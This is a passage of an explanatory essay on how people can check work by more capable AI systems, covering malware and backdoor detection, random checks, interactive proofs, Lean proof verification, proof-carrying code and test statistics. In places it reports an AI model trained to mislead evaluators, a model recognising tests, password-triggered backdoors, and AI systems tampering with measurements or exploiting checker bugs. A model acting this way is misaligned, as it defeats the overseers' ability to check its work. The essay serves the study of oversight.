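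False alarms are a serious problem because most software is clean. If ten programs in 10,000 contained a backdoor, an overseer with Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rates would catch about five of them and wrongly flag about 1,700 clean ones. Newer models would probably do better, given Astra's results on SRE-Bench, but that benchmark does not measure false alarms.

Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, published in August 2025, describes tests of a similar system on real malware. The system, Project Ire, uses language models, decompilers and other tools to decide whether a file is malicious. In a test on Windows drivers, 98% of the files it flagged were malware, and it found 83% of the malware. A harder test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems could not classify. In that test, 89% of the files it flagged were malware, but it found only 26%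 of the malware and flagged 4% of the harmless files.

These figures imply that slightly more than half of the files in the harder test were malware. If one file in a hundred had been malware and Ire had made errors at the same rates, only about 6% of the files it flagged would have been malicious.

Microsoft notes that no program can conclusively check a malware verdict, because features such as protection against analysis also appear in harmless software. Ire therefore records which function or other evidence supports each claim, and a separate tool checks its report against that record. In one case, the tool marked as unsupported Ire's claim that a function was there to hinder debugging. A security analyst can follow the record back to the code, but someone who cannot read machine code can see only that the evidence exists and has to trust Ire's description of it. According to its *Project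 Ire* page, Microsoft plans to use the system, under the name Binary Analyzer, in the organisation behind its Defender security products.

### Source code that a reviewer cannot follow

Having the source code does not guarantee that a reviewer can follow it. This C function gives the same answers as the gas calculation whenever the river is above the safe level:

```c
int f(int a,int b){return ~(b-a)+2<<1;}
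```

A C programmer knows every symbol here and could work out the arithmetic in a few minutes. A dictionary of C would not help her, so in the taxonomy she is short of time or skill. Ten thousand lines like this might take her months. With only an afternoon, she is nearly as badly placed as the county reviewer with the Burmese notice, except that she can check any single line an assistant points to.

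There can also be too much code to review, even if every line is clear. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If a colleague needed 20 minutes to review an engineer's daily code in 2024, reviewing it with the same care would now take over 15 hours. Anthropic's engineers spend more of their time on review than they used to, but they cannot be spending 45 times as much.

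*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against a surge in obvious faults, but weaker evidence that reviewers understood what they approved. A team usually reverses a change only after somebody notices a problem, so a well-hidden backdoor would not have affected the reversal rate.

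Training can also make wrong programs harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write programs that human evaluators would approve, then gave people a few minutes to judge each program. After the training, people approved more of the programs, although the programs were no more likely to be correct, and the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by about 18 percentage points. The wrong programs had become harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests that evaluators tried, even though nobody had asked the model to mislead anyone. The model was much weaker than current ones and the evaluators had little time, so the effect could be larger or smaller today.

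A tool can make review manageable by reducing how much a person has to read. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes LILY, which examines changes to a program for backdoors and reports only the suspicious lines. In one set of tests, new releases of the programming language PHP differed from earlier ones by an average of 2.1 million lines, while LILY's reports averaged 11 lines. The average report for each program tested was between one and 12 lines long, and every report included code that revealed the backdoor. A reviewer could read that much carefully in an afternoon. But LILY's reports cover only backdoors, so if a new release of the gas program subtracted the two inspection days by mistake, the reviewer would still have to find the error herself.

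## Checks that do not require reading the work

Someone who cannot follow a piece of work may still be able to check a claim about it. In Juba and Sudan's theorem, Bob could confirm the factors 17 and 23 by multiplying them, whatever language Alice spoke. Other checks let a weak overseer establish much larger claims. Each check covers only the stated property, so somebody still has to read and understand that statement.

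### Multiplying by a random vector

Suppose the county's flood forecast requires multiplying two tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. An AI system returns a third table, $C$, which is supposed to equal $AB$. Repeating the work by the school method would take 10,000³, or a trillion, multiplications.

The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a faster check in 1977. The overseer tosses a coin 10,000 times to make a list $r$ of zeros and ones, known as a random vector. She multiplies $B$ by $r$, multiplies $A$ by the result, and compares this with $C$ times $r$. If the two lists differ, $C$ is wrong. She never calculates $AB$, so each trial takes only about 300 million multiplications.

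In this small example, the system has written 51 where the true product has 50:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

| $r$ | $A(Br)$ | $Cr$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |

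Each trial misses an error with probability at most one half. Let $D = AB - C$, and suppose the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $D$ is not zero. Entry $i$ of $Dr$ is $D_{ij}r_j$ plus a sum that depends on the other coins. Whatever those coins show, the two possible values of $r_j$ give two different totals, and at most one of them is zero. The probability that twenty independent trials all miss the error is at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. Together, the trials take about 6 billion multiplications, under 1% of the work of recomputing $AB$.

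The overseer's coin tosses supply the randomness, so the bound holds whether the system's errors are deliberate or accidental. But she has to toss the coins after the system has committed to $C$. If the system could predict that she would use (1, 0), it could put all its errors in the second column. She must also know that $A$ and $B$ contain the right data, since a correct product of the wrong data, such as last year's river readings, would also pass.

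### Questioning a stronger prover

Interactive proofs, which let Bob test Alice's harder answers, extend this idea to a conversation between a weak verifier and a strong prover that may be lying. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced them in 1985.

In a standard illustration, a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and a friend tells her that one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks the friend whether she did. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. Twenty correct answers would therefore convince her that the balls differ, but not that either is red. Similarly, a reader may be able to tell two foreign words apart without knowing which one means "safe".

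A method called the sum-check protocol, from around 1990, makes it possible to build interactive proofs for every problem in PSPACE. The prover claims to know the total of a formula over every combination of zeros and ones. With 40 variables there are about a trillion combinations, too many for the verifier to add up. Two variables are enough to show the method:

$$g(x,y) = 3xy + x + 2$$

The four values are 2, 2, 3 and 6, so the true total is 13.

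1. The prover claims 13 and sends the total with $x$ left open, which is $5x+4$. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 4 + 9 = 13, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random $x$, say 7, for which the prover's expression gives 39. The prover now has to show that $g(7,0)+g(7,1)=39$ and sends $21y+9$. The verifier gets 9 + 30 = 39.
3. The verifier picks a random $y$, say 5, for which the second expression gives 114. It then works out $g(7,5)$ from the original formula and also gets 114.

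Suppose the prover had claimed 14. It would have needed a false expression that adds up to 14, such as $6x+4$, which agrees with the true one only at $x=0$. When the verifier picked 7, the prover would have had to justify 46 instead of 39, which takes another false expression. This continues until the last step, where the verifier does the calculation itself and catches the error, unless it happened to pick one of the few numbers where the true and false expressions agree. In practice, both sides calculate with remainders after division by a large prime. With 40 variables like these and a prime near a billion, a false claim goes undetected at most about once in 25 million attempts.

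The verifier needs a formula, and someone must confirm that it expresses the real question. Nobody has a formula for what "qapla" means, so such a proof could not settle that dispute. For the hardest problems, an honest prover might also need an impractical amount of computing. Researchers have adapted these proofs to show that a particular neural network produced a particular output. That could assure the county reviewer that an approved model wrote her Burmese notice, but not that the notice is safe.

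In 2024, Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum trained models to prove their own answers correct. One small transformer had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 391 and 299 the answer is 23, and the proof consists of the numbers −3 and 4. The verifier confirms that 23 divides both numbers, then that

$$(-3)\times 391 + 4\times 299 = 23$$

Any number that divides 391 and 299 must also divide the left-hand side, so it cannot be larger than 23.

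A model trained only to give answers was right almost every time but could not prove its answers correct. After learning from examples of accepted proofs, the model proved about 60% of its answers, and about 96% when the examples included intermediate steps. The verifier is a fixed program, unlike the one in prover–verifier games, and it does not accept a wrong answer however the model was trained. An accepted proof therefore shows an overseer that a particular answer is correct, whereas from an accuracy of 99% she could only estimate how often to expect an error. But someone must first write a verifier for the task, which is easy for divisors and very hard for safety notices.

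### Proofs that no person had understood

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of results from an unreleased model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is at least as hard as solving any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

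Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that almost none of the proofs had apparently been understood by anyone yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards one of these proofs. The proof assistant Lean had accepted it, although she found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help".

On 24 November, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which had been the subject of an open online collaboration that Kalai started in 2010 (Kalai 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*). The conjecture held that one can get from any corner of a polytope, a many-dimensional relative of shapes such as the cube, to any other by following a number of edges that is at most a polynomial in the number of dimensions and faces. Huiberts had not looked at the proof when she wrote, in *The poly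 Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, "I see they have a Lean certificate so I believe the claim". An AI model told her that the smallest counterexample in the paper has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, so nobody will confirm it by inspecting the shape.

Checking a proof in Lean takes no insight. A model may find the proof by any method and write it in a condensed form. Lean expands this into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier steps. For example, a step may derive that 12 is even from the facts that every multiple of 4 is even and that 12 is a multiple of 4. The kernel rejects the proof if even one step in ten million is invalid, and a longer proof only takes more computing.

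That can take a lot of computing. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Lean's creator, de Moura, mentions another project of more than 50 million lines.

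An overseer also has to check that the proof has no gaps. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing argument and carry on. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, a single command lists every assumption behind a theorem, including any "sorry", and a normal proof should depend on at most three standard axioms.

### When the checker is wrong

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The disproof passed the kernel because the kernel failed to check one part of a definition.

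It also passed nanoda, an independent checker, because of a second, unrelated bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the version of nanoda was a week old and that its developers had already fixed that bug. The Lean team fixed its own bug within an hour of the report. *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) acknowledges that the bug could defeat even the strictest check the manual recommends.

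Paulson (2026) argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Lean puts too much into its kernel, and said he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a specialised AI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. This answers part of Paulson's objection, although the mistakes turned up in a deliberate search for bugs rather than in somebody's proof.

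Lean now comes with several independent kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof. Compiler bugs could still affect con-leche, so the team wrote a second version in another programming language. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians used con-leche in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

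Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. The manual still classes unreviewed AI proofs as possibly malicious. This seems a sensible precaution for an overseer, because a model trying to get a false theorem accepted needs only one invalid proof to pass the checkers.

### The statement and its definitions

The kernel cannot check whether a theorem means what people think it means. Xena gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. The attempted statement is false because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Its author would therefore discover the mistake when they could not prove it.

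A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because a proof will then be accepted. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made such a mistake with Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero. Karazoupis used this to write a statement that looks like the conjecture but is satisfied by the primes 3 and 3 for every even number from 6 upwards. For 20, for example, 3 + 3 − 20 counts as 0. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, since the statement was true, but 3 and 3 added up to the target for only one of 999,998 even numbers.

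A careful reader would catch that trick in one line, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Xena describes a formal proof by the AI company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large family of algebraic structures. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because most mistakes in such a list would have made the theorem false.

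In other cases, the Lean code proves less than the paper claims. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but someone who saw only that the paper came with Lean code might assume that Lean had checked the main result.

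An overseer can avoid some of this reading by writing the theorem statement herself. With a tool called comparator, she puts the theorem and its definitions in one file, and the AI system supplies the proof in another. The tool checks that the theorem statements in both files match exactly, that the kernels accept the proof, and that the proof uses no extra axioms. She then has to understand only her own file and the libraries it uses, though her file could still contain a mistake.

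The Lean proof may also differ from the paper that accompanies it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. An AI system that translates a flawed written argument into Lean can replace the flawed part with a valid one. If the statement is right, the theorem is still proved, but someone who reads the paper to find out why it is true may be studying a different argument from the one Lean checked, like a reviewer whose English account does not match the Burmese page.

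Results without a Lean proof are less secure. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) notes that OpenAI warns in its repository that some of them "could have issues", and Xena reports that three papers were retracted over a sign error. In December, OpenAI released two proofs that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false, only one of them with a Lean version. The other builds on ideas that Morrison helped develop. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison, who is better placed than almost anyone to read that proof, joked that without a Lean version "maybe it is nonsense", and began writing one.

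### Programs that arrive with a proof

A supplier can also attach a proof to a program, a method George Necula described in 1997 as proof-carrying code. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a program may use only its own part of the computer's memory. A tool on the recipient's machine goes through the compiled program and produces a logical formula that holds only if the program obeys the policy. The supplier provides a proof of the formula, and a small program on the recipient's machine checks the proof before the supplier's program runs.

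Suppose the county's gas program stores 30 daily river readings, each taking up four bytes, and looks one up like this:

```c
if (day >= 0 && day < 30) return level[day];
```

The formula is that for every whole number `day` from 0 to 29, the read starts between 0 and 116 bytes from the beginning of the table, which is true and easy to prove. If the supplier deleted the test, the formula would have to hold for every value of `day`, including 5,000, and no proof would exist. The recipient does not need the source code and does not have to trust the supplier. If an attacker alters the program in transit, the proof either fails or still shows that the altered program obeys the policy.

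The eBPF verifier in Linux does a similar job on a very large number of computers. eBPF lets administrators load small programs into the core of the operating system, for instance to filter network traffic. These programs come without a proof, so the verifier does the analysis itself. It follows the paths a program could take, tracks the range of values each variable could have, and rejects the program if it cannot establish that every memory access is in bounds and that the program will finish. It therefore rejects some safe programs. It can also make mistakes. At a hacking contest in 2020, Manfred Paul took control of a Linux machine by exploiting an error in how the verifier calculated those ranges.

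CompCert, a verified C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code prescribes. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested compilers with randomly generated programs. Every other compiler they tried sometimes produced wrong code, but they found no such error in the verified parts of CompCert in six years of processor time. An overseer can read the source instead of the machine code if she trusts the compiler's own binary, though Thompson's argument gives her reason to question that binary.

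None of these guarantees concerns the author's intentions. The faulty gas program that subtracted the two inspection days uses memory safely, and a verified compiler would preserve its mistake. In 2021, engineers from the software company Datadog presented ebpfkit, a set of eBPF programs that let an intruder hide on a machine and steal data. The verifier accepted them because they broke none of its rules. A memory-safety proof rules out a large class of attacks, including some by authors who mean harm, but the overseer must read the policy to know which attacks it covers.

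### What passing a test supports

An overseer can also ignore how a program works and see whether it gives the right results. Let $p$ be the share of cases in which it fails. If the test cases are independent, it passes all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The overseer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The highest rate left is

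$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 passes, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. To get below one in a million, she would need three million passes.

The overseer can test the program without reading it, but she has to know the right answer in each case, and the cases have to resemble those that arise in use. The original gas program would pass 300 tests in which the river was above the safe level of 6 metres, but with the river at 3 metres it returns −4 days, even though the inspection still takes two days.

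The bound does not apply if the system can tell a test from real use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. US regulators said in 2015 that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have revealed the excess. A language model may find similar clues in the wording of a test, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks.

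A backdoor can escape random testing without any such judgement. If a program misbehaves only when it receives one particular 40-bit password, a million random tests have about a one-in-a-million chance of including that password.

One solution is to test a random sample of real work. The county office could wait until the system has written a batch of Burmese notices, pick 60 at random, and pay a Burmese speaker to read them. If all 60 are sound, the office can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the batch are faulty. The system cannot treat the sampled notices differently, because the office picks them after they are written. Somebody still has to read Burmese, but only for a fraction of the notices. The result applies only to that batch, and it does not show which of the unread notices contain errors.

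### Judging by outcomes

For tasks without known answers, an overseer might judge the system by what happens afterwards. Christiano warned in a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*, that this favours goals that are easy to measure. A system can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it can see how he votes, but it cannot learn in the same way to help him work out whether he should. A system could also reduce reported crimes without preventing any.

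A capable system might also tamper with the measurement. If a developer rewarded the system in the diamond example for what the camera shows, interfering with the camera would score as well as guarding the diamond, and might be easier.

People can check many tasks by their outcomes. They can see whether a bridge carries traffic, whether a movement is a backflip, or whether residents have gas. People have long relied on surgeons and other experts whose work they could not follow, partly by looking at their results. Checking outcomes works well when the outcome comes soon, mistakes are tolerable, and the system cannot influence the people or instruments that record the outcome. For example, counts of inspection requests kept by the gas utility are better evidence than a dashboard run by the AI system. Checking outcomes works less well when the harm appears years later or when even one failure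 is unacceptable.

### How much anyone can specify

Proofs avoid the problem of AI systems recognising tests, because a proof covers every case in the statement being proved, but somebody has to write that statement. Supporters and sceptics of formally guaranteed AI safety disagree mainly about how widely this approach can be applied.

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI system's actions meet the specification within the model. If an AI system controlled a county's gas valves, the model would cover the county's river and pipes, and the specification might be that no gas may enter a pipe that a technician has not inspected.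 The proof could also show that the chance of a violation is below some limit.

Supporters think a short list of unacceptable outcomes in a limited setting could be enough, without anyone having to write down everything people value. The system that produced the plan could remain completely unreadable. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that proof is the only safe basis for controlling systems much more intelligent than people, because no amount of intelligence can make a false theorem provable.

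Andrew Dickson replied in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, and that things in the physical world don't have exact definitions. He doubted that anyone could prove a new DNA sequence harmless, because that would require an accurate model of the human body. The valve proof would likewise depend on accurate pipe records, and on whether "inspected" meant that a competent person had looked at the pipe or that someone had ticked a box.

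An older objection, that proofs take too much labour, is now much weaker. In 2009, a team in Australia finished proving that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of C, met its specification. The proof took some 20 person-years. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents wrote 613,318 lines of Lean about CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. The two projects proved different kinds of things, but writing proofs plainly takes less human labour than it did.

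The specification remained difficult even there, because Python has no precise written definition and in practice means whatever CPython does. The agents therefore copied CPython's functions into Lean line by line and tested each copy against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs. The proofs are about these copies rather than CPython itself. If a copy matched on 30,000 random inputs, the 3/n rule would put the mismatch rate below about one in 10,000 for similar inputs, but the test would be weak evidence about rare ones.

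The work was still useful, because writing a proof forces the author to state what a function does in every case. It led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that could crash Python or corrupt its memory. Doing the same for the gas program would probably have exposed the −4 days, since the author would have had to state what the program should return when the river is below 6 metres.

Bastounis and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, so none can be guaranteed to translate it faithfully into a formal language. This is a worst-case result, and most theorems are much easier to state formally. But mathematical prose is unusually precise, and an instruction such as "do not relight the heater until it is safe" is more ambiguous.

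Restricting a task can make it easier to specify. The county office could ask Burmese speakers to approve 50 standard sentences, with gaps for dates and phone numbers. A short program could then confirm that each notice contains only those sentences, and the reviewer could check the numbers herself. Nobody would have to translate the finished notices, as long as the approved sentences were safe in any combination. This would prevent the system from dropping a "not", but also from warning residents about anything the 50 sentences did not cover.
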